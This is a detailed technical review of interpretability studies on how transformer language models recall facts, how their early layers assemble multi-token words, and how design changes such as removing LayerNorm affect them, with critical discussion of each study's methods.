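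After 40 layers of GPT-2 XL, the list for "Iron Man" includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The measure captures related words, which may not reflect true facts about the subject. For example, the list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The embeddings contain much less of this. Averaging the embeddings of a subject's tokens gave an attributes rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. To find what adds the rest, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at the subject's last token. Zeroing the early MLPs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. Some of the 88% may be damage from mismatch, as with any zero ablation.

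They also blocked the final token from attending to the subject in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final token apparently receives information about the question ("is in downtown") first and about the subject afterwards.

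In 68.2% of the prompts, the answer was the highest-scoring token in the vector that at least one attention sublayer wrote to the final token. Geva and colleagues call this extraction. At that depth, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Attention therefore raises one related word above hundreds of others rather than just copying the subject's top-scoring word.

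Their most informative result about layer 0 comes from giving later attention sublayers out-of-date vectors. When the subject's vectors came from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half. When the vectors for the other words were raw embeddings, extraction happened in only 5% of prompts, compared with 59% when they came from just after layer 0. Later layers did little more to make those other words usable for extraction.

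This fits the evidence that later heads in GPT-2 get a token's identity from layer 0's output. It doesn't show that layer 0 adds new information about those words, because the raw embeddings may contain the same information in a form that later heads can't use.

### How much distant text reaches the early layers

If the early layers mainly work on names and other groups of neighbouring tokens, text further back should hardly affect them. A team at Google DeepMind tested this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from 2023. They recorded the residual stream at tokens in ordinary text, deleted everything except the last five or ten tokens, and recorded it again. For each layer they computed

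cos(x_full − μ, x_short − μ),

where μ is the average vector over all tokens. Subtracting it keeps the component they share from inflating the similarity.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and it usually stayed below 1 with ten tokens, so some distant information reaches those layers. The team calls this a soft specialization. The similarity fell mostly between layers 0 and 10, so most of the distant context also arrives within those layers.

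When they kept only the current token and a start token, the similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even immediately after layer 0. Layer 0 of this model therefore depends on more than the current token, although Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as a function of that token alone.

However, the fall in similarity may overstate how much the early layers use the distant text. After truncation, a head that normally spreads its attention over 200 tokens has to spread it over five, so its output can change even if it was not drawing any specific information from the text that was removed.

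After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and much lower for punctuation. This may be because the model has to join fragments before it can use distant context, but can use that context for a comma right away. Cutting the text can also make a later full stop the first one, and in some models the first full stop develops a very long vector.

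### Restoration scores and editing

If patching can locate a fact in a model, it should also show where to edit that fact. Meng and colleagues used their results to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the vector for a subject, such as the Space Needle, leads to a new answer, such as Paris.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this link on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the restoration score at a range of layers and then edited the fact at each of those layers. They scored the edits by

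(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

Restoration scores did not predict which edits would work. At layer 5, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between restoration scores and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding restoration scores raised this only to 94.8%.

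One reason for caution is that ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for the restoration scores to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more to explain, but the restoration scores still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, the same input that causal tracing uses.

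Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a normal run carries the information, while editing shows where a change can override it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a strong enough write at one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

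Meng and colleagues had already proposed something close to this, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. Hase and colleagues found the idea surprising because each layer depends on receiving the right input from the layers before it. Lad and colleagues later found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers does little harm, which makes the idea less surprising.

The objection is mainly about choosing a layer. Tracing also pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at other positions.

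### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues found redundancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which is more direct evidence that different layers can supply the same fact. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first looked for the point at which the name needs no further processing. They copied the name's vectors from one layer's output into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". The main route ends at the earliest layer for which it did.

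They then searched for layers before that point that the name could skip. They filled the skipped layers with vectors for another name, such as Bill Gates, so that anything those layers passed on to later positions would favour the wrong answer. Finally, they repeated the search without requiring the route to end at the same layer, and often found a second route.

| Average over facts, unless stated | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
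|---|---|---|
| End of the main route | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Layers used on the main route | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| End of the second route | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
| Layers used on the second route | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Retrieving a fact therefore usually takes several layers, but they are not always consecutive. In about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one route could be joined to the end of the other.

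Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models ever use the second routes without intervention. The depth of these routes also depends on the method. In Llama, they ended at layer 17.7 on average when the skipped layers received an earlier vector for the same name, and at layer 13.9 when the vector was for a different name. The search adds layers one at a time and does not test every combination, so it probably misses some routes.

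Patching one position at one layer is often not enough to restore the right answer. In a further test, Hochman and colleagues inserted the vector from the end of the main route into all later layers, but gave the earlier layers the other name. Llama failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In these cases, later positions seem to need something from the name before the main route ends.

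The wrong name in the earlier layers could also have affected those positions. To remove it, the researchers put the final vector into every layer, including the first. Llama still failed in 37.0% of cases and Qwen in 62.7%. This version is also flawed, because the first layers receive a vector unlike their usual input.

In about 15% of routes, later positions needed the right name as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, since a single layer should not be enough to work out someone's mother tongue. This may happen because attention in layer 0 copies part of the name itself to later positions, where subsequent layers can process it.

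They also checked whether the models first build a vector that stands for the complete name. They took the vector at the name's last token and inserted it into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe what the vector represents. The model produced the full name at some point on only 12.9% of the main routes in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Either recall does not need this step, or this prompt fails to detect it.

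Hochman and colleagues offer their own explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If a name has to pass through several transformations, editing any necessary one can succeed, even if the fact is not stored there. They did not edit any facts to test this.

### From the subject to the final token

Some prompts already contain the answer, so the model does not have to recall it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the next word should be "linguist". The target prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". They patched every position at every layer in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Patching was effective at the subject of the first sentence in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers.

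They then asked whether they could build the patch from separate vectors for the word and its role. In their model of the activations, each word has a vector f and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector r. The product f ⊗ r contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, so (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) gives 3, 4, 6 and 8. The activation is approximately a sum of these products, multiplied by a matrix W, plus a constant. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should therefore change the activation by

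W · ((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

Zhang and McCoy fitted the vectors and W separately for each layer and used this difference to construct activations without running the second prompt. These activations gave almost the same restoration scores as ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 and average differences of about 0.001 in all three models.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the architecture fixes many of the scores. But the constructed patches also reproduced the shift from the subject to the final token, and the architecture does not determine the details of that shift.

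It is less clear that the experiment tests sentence roles. The vector at "linguist" can depend only on "the linguist", because the model has not yet reached the verb, so a patch there restores the word and at most a guess about its role. All the sentences also had the same structure, so the subject was always the second word. Because "student" appears twice, the models could also find the answer by choosing the occupation that is not repeated, much as GPT-2 small chooses between John and Mary. A more direct test would put the same words in different roles.

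The layer where the shift happens depends on the task. In an informal test of about 40 prompts on GPT-2 XL, the information reached the final token at around layers 7 to 13 for fixed strings such as ".co.uk", 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and 25 to 35 for facts. The factual prompts were also harder for the model and usually longer, which may also have contributed to the difference.

### Readable early, effective late

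A researcher can sometimes read a property from a vector at a depth where patching the same vector has almost no effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of its conversation partner. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, in roles from high-school student to professor. The speakers never stated their credentials, so their expertise showed only in how they wrote.

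The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the partner's level from the representation at the last token before each reply. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40 of 80.

Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise and patched the vector at this token. They scored each patch with a classifier at the last layer. The restoration score was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise. They conclude that the model represents its partner's expertise early but does not use it until much later.

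The shift from subject to final token suggests a simpler explanation. The evidence of expertise is in the partner's earlier messages, which the patch leaves unchanged. After a patch at layer 8, attention heads can still bring information from those messages to the final token and override the patch. By layer 36, most of that transfer may be over. The model could then be using early information about expertise despite the low score, because later attention can replace the patched copy at the final token.

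The evidence that the model acts on the late representation is also weak. If expertise is hard to read in the second half of the network, a classifier at the last layer measures it poorly. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions was only about 10⁻⁸, so no token's probability changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The experiment shows that a late patch persists to the last layer, but gives little evidence that it changes what the model writes.

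### What an early restoration site means

A high restoration score at an early layer means the vector contains enough information to bring back the answer if the rest of the network then processes it. To test how much the early vectors depend on that processing, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP outputs at that position at their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. In GPT-2 XL, the early vectors therefore restore facts largely because the MLPs in the middle layers process them.

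The equivalent stage can come much earlier in other models and for other facts. *Fact Finding* also examines how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport, and reduces this step to the MLPs in layers 2 to 6. A patch just before layer 2 could therefore restore the sport even if the patched vector identified only the athlete.

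## How the first layers assemble a word from its pieces

Before a model can recall an athlete's sport, it must identify the athlete, whose name is often split into several tokens. Place names such as "Muskegon" and many ordinary words are split too. Detokenization combines these tokens into a representation of the whole word or name. In a decoder-only model, this representation can form only at the word's last token or later, because earlier tokens can't use information from later ones.

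### What researchers can read at the last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces ("ca" and "ts"). At each layer they compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. By layer 15, the closest row belonged to the whole word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

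Words that always have several tokens need a different test, since the table has no row for them. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. They suggest that these words are missing from the model's inner lexicon, the set of words it can represent with one vector whether or not they have their own token. The prompt may also fail for some words that the model does know.

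In the second test, the inserted vector passes through all the layers again, so those layers could finish assembling a word that was still incomplete at layer 5. Success shows that the vector contains enough information to identify the word, even if the word is not yet in its final form. This may be why the second test succeeds at much earlier layers than the comparison with the table.

A third test compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling the same pieces. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89% accuracy from the last piece's vector at layer 13, but with only 61% accuracy from the second-to-last piece of longer words. The difference between the vectors of words and nonwords therefore depends mostly on the word being complete, and common sequences of pieces are not enough to produce it.

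Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that information about a word's pieces also seems to disappear at its last token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from vectors in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. Other tokens showed no such fall. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure.

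The information about a word's pieces has probably changed form rather than disappeared. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama 2 model could write out all the pieces of most words from one vector at layers 5 to 7. Once a vector identifies the word "northeastern", the model can work out the spelling, even if a linear probe can no longer find the token "astern" in the vector.

Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to list the multi-token items that each model treats as units, but it detected individual words poorly, even though the pattern is real on average. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were words or names. These made up under 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

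Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps in how the model assembles a word. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first token, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. Single-token words attend less to the token before them at first, and more later. The MLPs then write vectors close to the whole word's embedding, a few layers before the residual stream comes close to it.

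To test whether these MLP outputs matter, the researchers split country names in two and asked for the capitals. Llama 2 7B answered 88% of the questions correctly. Deleting the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, which came from about 5% of the layers, reduced accuracy to 41%. Deleting an equal number of random MLP outputs reduced it to 74%.

### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, trace the process to individual sublayers and attention heads, again mainly in Llama 2 7B. They also use words that have a token of their own, so that each word comes with a reference answer. They run the model once on the single token "poor" and once on the pieces "po|or", each time with only the start token in front. Then they compute

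canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole),

where h_split is the residual stream at the last piece after layer 30, and h_whole is the stream at the single token after the same layer. The model has 32 layers, and they avoid the last one because it reshapes the stream for the next prediction.

A canonicity of 1 means that the model produces a vector in the same direction whether or not the word was split. The vectors of different words share a large component, so the realistic floor is above 0. Busigin and Pinter found an average of about 0.43 when they compared failed splits with the whole-word vector of a different word.

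Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour well. The model's top prediction for the next token after a split word matched its prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

The model's predictions depend on how a word is split, as well as on the word itself. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts much the same words as after the unsplit "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

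### Pairs that share one piece

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter arranged the splits in pairs. Each pair has one successful split and one failed one, and they share either the last piece or the first:

| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
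| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

The last piece of "po|or" and "err|or" starts with the same vector, the embedding of "or". Any later difference at "or" must therefore begin with attention bringing in information from "po" or "err".

In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the vectors at "fo" are identical at every layer, so attention can copy only the same information from them. The difference between the two words' representations must come from the last piece and from how the model combines it with "fo".

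Busigin and Pinter then copy one sublayer's output at the last piece of a successful split, patch it in at the last piece of a failed split, and compare the result with the whole-word vector for the successfully split word. If the patch works, the vector for "err|or" ends up close to the one for "poor". Patching layer 1 attention, for example, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits averaged 0.91, so the patch closed 0.25 of the 0.47 gap, a restoration score of 0.53.

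### Attention brings in the first piece

That 53% was the largest effect of any single sublayer when the pairs shared their last piece. The paper counts layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second block. The MLPs had smaller effects, peaking at 28% at layer 2, and they could have been passing on what attention had already written.

Nothing in layer 0 had any effect. Busigin and Pinter say this is because the last piece has not yet received anything from the first, but layer 0 also has attention heads, which could have read from "po". The experiment shows only that anything they did read made no difference to the assembly of the word. For Llama 2 7B, this supports Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as a function of the current token. It also gives layer 0 a plausible role, because the heads in layer 1 copy the first piece as layer 0 left it.

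Three of layer 1's 32 heads do most of this copying. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above the 24% from adding those two results, so each head's contribution helps more when the others are present. Almost all of the effect came through the value vectors at the first piece, which carry the information a head copies. Changing the queries, keys or attention patterns, which determine which positions it copies from, had very little effect.

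The vectors that these heads write are only slightly similar to the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This is still more than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016 in absolute value. About 0.3% of the vector's squared length lies in the word's direction, yet the strength of this component had a rank correlation of 0.52 with how well the model assembled the word. Busigin and Pinter describe the component as a nudge, but the other 99.7% could matter more if the MLP uses it.

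Heads that copy from the previous token are common, so the effect might not be specific to split words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These phrases have no single-token reference, so they compared each patched vector with the source run's final vector. On this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary phrases and 50.8% for split words. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they selected the split words for a large difference in outcome and mention no such selection for the phrases, but it is hard to explain an eightfold difference by that alone.

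The patch also changed the model's predictions. In the failed splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the source's whole word in 3.5% of cases. Patching layer 1 attention raised this to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. Patching in attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

### The MLP combines it with the last piece

When the words in a pair shared their first piece, patching layer 1 attention closed just 1% of the gap. The attention outputs were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, even though "lder" and "od" produce different queries and could have attended to "fo" by different amounts. For head 27, the similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.144 for words with different first pieces. Copying the failed run's attention output into the successful run lowered the result only from 0.94 to 0.92.

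By contrast, patching the layer 1 MLP closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention supplies a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. They also take the attention result as proof that the signal is not a general mark of success, since the heads produce almost the same output in both runs but the model gets only one of the words right.

The evidence for the MLP is a little weaker than the evidence for attention, because the last pieces differ in these pairs. The MLP's output for "fo|lder" contains information about "lder", so some of the 53% may come from supplying that piece rather than from combining the pieces. Patching in the output from another word with the same ending, such as "ho|lder", would control for this. However, the layer 0 MLP's output also depends on "lder", and patching it did not produce any meaningful reconstruction,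 so evidently not just any information about the last piece is enough.

Layer 0 appears more important under ablation. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece to zero reduced canonicity in successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Doing the same in layer 0 caused comparable damage, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The layer 0 MLP therefore seems necessary for assembling the word but can't turn one word into another, as one would expect if it prepares each piece separately. However, zeroing its output also gives layer 1 an unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the damage.

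The layer 1 MLP in Llama 2 7B also makes the start token's vector enormously long. The patches and ablations described here don't change the start token, so they don't interfere with this.

### Does the MLP look words up?

According to one influential account, an MLP works like a table of keys and values. Each hidden unit responds to a certain pattern in the input (the key) and writes a fixed vector (the value). On this view, "po" followed by "or" would call up a stored vector for "poor".

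To test for discrete lookup, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They saw no threshold or step and concluded that this rules out discrete lookup.

But the experiment can't distinguish the two accounts, because it changes the output after the MLP has already computed it. Suppose the MLP were a perfect lookup table that finds the right entry and writes its stored vector m. Let m be as long as the existing stream h and perpendicular to it, and let h + m be the correct result. The cosine similarity between h + αm and h + m is then

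(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²)).

This is 0.71 for α = 0, 0.95 for α = 0.5, 1 for α = 1, 0.95 for α = 2 and 0.86 for α = 4. A pure lookup would therefore produce the same smooth rise and fall, at least before later layers act on the result. A better test would be to scale the attention signal into the MLP and see whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

Busigin and Pinter cite Kaplan and colleagues as proponents of lookup, but Kaplan and colleagues hold a milder view. They describe the inner lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word and more than one layer able to retrieve it, which is compatible with a smooth response. Both groups agree that the early MLPs help produce the word, but neither shows whether the MLPs recall stored words or apply a more general rule for joining pieces.

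### Words in more than two pieces

A word in four pieces, such as "part|ic|ipa|tion", differs from "ant|ic|ipa|tion" only in the first piece, so information about that piece has to travel three positions to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter measured how many layers this takes by patching the whole residual stream at the last piece after each layer. The patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, by layer 5 for three-piece words, and by only layer 6 for six-piece words.

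Distance matters as well as the number of pieces. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the patch reached 80% by layer 3 instead of layer 5.

The pieces in between help pass the information along. To show this, the researchers replaced the vectors at positions such as "ic" and "ipa" in a successful run with those from the failed run. The tokens at these positions are the same in both runs, so their vectors can differ only in what they have gathered from the first piece. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer later with each step to the right.

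Replacing all the intermediate vectors at once reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In two-piece words, a complete failure to assemble the word lowers canonicity by about 55%, from 0.95 to 0.43. If it falls to a similar level in longer words, the 21% drop is more than a third of the largest possible drop. The rest of the information presumably reaches the last piece directly. In five-piece words, replacing the intermediate vectors together caused a drop 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing them separately, so these vectors can partly compensate for one another.

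The intermediate positions may also do some of the assembly. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) inserted vectors from each piece into a prompt that encourages repetition, much as Kaplan and colleagues did, but also checked for parts of words. For "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the second piece in the model's first layer, and "Layla" at the third piece by the fifth. They saw the same progression from shorter to longer prefixes in several languages, including Gujarati. A relay might therefore pass on a partly built word instead of a plain copy of the first piece, though the patching results are compatible with either.

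### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated their main tests on twelve models from eight families. In every one, the last piece first read from the earlier piece and the MLPs did their word-specific work in the same layers or just after. The number of layers varied a great deal, as these nine models show:

| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed after layer 1, two pieces | 80% closed, two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
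|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 82.8% | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 60.5% | layer 2 | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 51.9% | layer 2 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 59.9% | layer 3 | layer 5 | layer 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 62.2% | layer 3 | layer 5 | layer 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 51.0% | layer 5 | layer 10 | layer 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 4.0% | layer 5 | layer 8 | layer 11 |
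| GPT-2 XL | learned | 2.3% | layer 7 | layer 14 | layer 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 15.7% | layer 10 | layer 13 | layer 14 |

Models with rotary positions need 1 to 5 layers to assemble a two-piece word according to the paper's summary, or 1 to 3 according to its table. Models with learned position vectors need 5 to 10, and those with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, fall in between. No other property that Busigin and Pinter compared, including size, depth, tokenizer and training data, divides the models the same way. Block design doesn't explain the difference either, since the rotary models include both Pythia, which has parallel blocks, and Llama 2, which has sequential ones.

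One proposal is that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned position vectors must first compute which positions are adjacent. *CRoPE* (2026) makes a similar argument from theory, using a toy task in which a token's identity determines how far away the model should attend. It argues that a single attention layer can do this with rotary positions but not with absolute ones, because the input embedding fixes the balance between token and position information.

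Busigin and Pinter say they have not tested their explanation, and one finding fits it poorly. Kamoda and colleagues found that some layer 0 heads in GPT-2 small, which uses learned position vectors, already favour nearby tokens and tokens that would complete a word. GPT-2 small was not among the twelve models, and a general preference for nearby tokens is less precise than picking out the one just before. But layer 0 can evidently get some relative position from learned position vectors.

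In GPT-2 XL, some information from the first piece may already have reached the last piece by layer 1, despite the low early scores. The patch changes only the last piece, so attention in later layers can still draw on the target's first piece and override the patch. In the models with learned positions, the first piece remains essential through layers 5 to 8. The 80% mark therefore shows when the transfer of information to the last piece is nearly complete, and the transfer could begin much earlier.

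The five models with learned positions come from three families, all from 2022 or before, so something other than position encoding could explain the difference. Perhaps the closest comparison is between GPT-Neo 1.3B and Pythia 1B, which are similar in size and trained on the same data. GPT-Neo reaches 80% at layer 5 and Pythia at layer 3. The results are also less comparable across models than the table suggests, because Busigin and Pinter adjusted the minimum gap between the two members of a pair for each model. The minimum was 0.30 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-Neo, where small disturbances could have a large effect on the percentages. Training two otherwise identical models with different position encodings would be a much stronger test.

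### Predicting failure from the early layers

If the word is mostly in place by layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the vector there should show whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, where assembly succeeded, and the 20% with the lowest, where it failed, and computed the average layer 2 vector for each group. They then scored held-out splits by how far their vectors lie along the direction from the failed group's average to the successful group's.

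This simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. It reached 0.97 when refitted on the split words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe fitted on isolated words and applied to different words in sentences still reached 0.91. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

Leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier, so accuracy on all splits would be lower. The probe might also rely partly on the last piece alone. Several of the paper's failed examples end in a single letter, such as "show|n" and "media|n", and a probe could learn to associate such endings with failure. The last piece can't fully explain the score, though, because its identity is available from the start, while the score rises over the first few layers.

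### Words that always have several tokens

Canonicity requires a single-token version of each word, so the experiments leave out words like "Muskegon", for which detokenization matters most. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they can't say whether the same mechanism handles such words. The artificial splits are also unusual inputs, because a tokenizer always divides a given word in the same way. The split "po|or" would hardly ever have appeared in Llama 2 7B's training data, while the pieces of a real multi-token name may have appeared thousands of times.

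In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) compared the similarity of word vectors in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of how related the words are. For pairs of single-token words, similarity between rows of the embedding table already had a rank correlation of more than 0.6 with the ratings. For pairs of multi-token words, the correlation was only 0.15 in Mistral and 0.06 in Llama, but it rose to 0.59 and 0.51 when measured with the vectors at each word's last token around layers 5 and 6. The correlation for single-token words rose by at most 0.06 over the same layers, so the improvement is largely specific to words that the model must assemble from pieces.

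Oskin places the assembly between layers 2 and 6 in both models, slightly later than the artificial splits suggest for Llama 2. The early MLPs again appear essential. Without those in layers 1 to 3, the best attention head's score for distinguishing multi-token words fell from 0.92 to 0.62. Reversing the order of the pieces gave a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the original, so the model must do more than add them up.

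Later layers seem to read an assembled word from its last token, where its representation is complete. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier text instead of its exact tokens, and these heads attend to the ends of multi-token words.

Models often handle artificial splits well, despite the lack of practice. In *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its average benchmark performance when the prompts were split at random. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, did much worse at writing replies. They seemed to process the text correctly but treat the splits as misspellings and imitate them, producing words such as "haviin". The model in the Word Factory experiments is apparently a base model, so some of its odd predictions after split words could come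 from imitation even when it has assembled the word correctly.

When text is split into single characters, the depth at which the usual tokens become readable varies between models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, measured how many of a text's usual tokens they could read from the residual stream when the model received only characters. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers made fewer tokens readable in all three models they tested. But Gemma 2 9B recovered most tokens early, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter early and most of the others only in the middle to late layers. Both models use rotary positions, so position encoding alone doesn't determine when a word becomes readable.

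Readability also predicted performance poorly across model families. On one science test, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% of the tokens and lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% and lost 2.3 points.

English may be an especially easy case. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three models on random splits in 27 languages. Average performance fell by about 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B, with larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Performance fell comparatively little in English, the only language used in the Word Factory experiments.

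## Changing the design of the model to test the account

Patching and ablation disturb a trained model, which may then fail for reasons unrelated to the part under study. Changing the design and training the model further, or from scratch, reduces this problem because the other parts can adapt. According to the account, layer 0 adds a much longer vector to a short embedding, the next few layers join pieces into words, and normalization removes information about the stream's length from the sublayers' inputs. Each claim predicts the effects of certain design changes. But most people who made such changes wanted better or more efficient models, so they often measured only the loss.

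### Removing the normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. The altered models divide each vector by a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens, instead of by the vector's own standard deviation. Making this change everywhere at once broke the models beyond repair, so they changed one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model between changes, for 300 to 800 training steps in total. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for just as long with normalization in place.

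| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses are for held-out text of the kind used in fine-tuning. On the Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130 because it failed badly on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

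The account predicts that the first token's vector can't stay enormous in a model with a constant divisor, because a vector ten times longer than average would reach the next sublayer at ten times the usual size. GPT-2 Medium matched this prediction. With LayerNorm, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to attention rather than an MLP. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network. The fine-tuning included a penalty on differences in length between positions, which encourages this result, but the same change appeared in runs without the penalty.

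Attention to the first token fell much less than its norm did. The share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention dropped from 55.3% to 45.3%, which is further evidence that attention sinks don't depend on massive activations.

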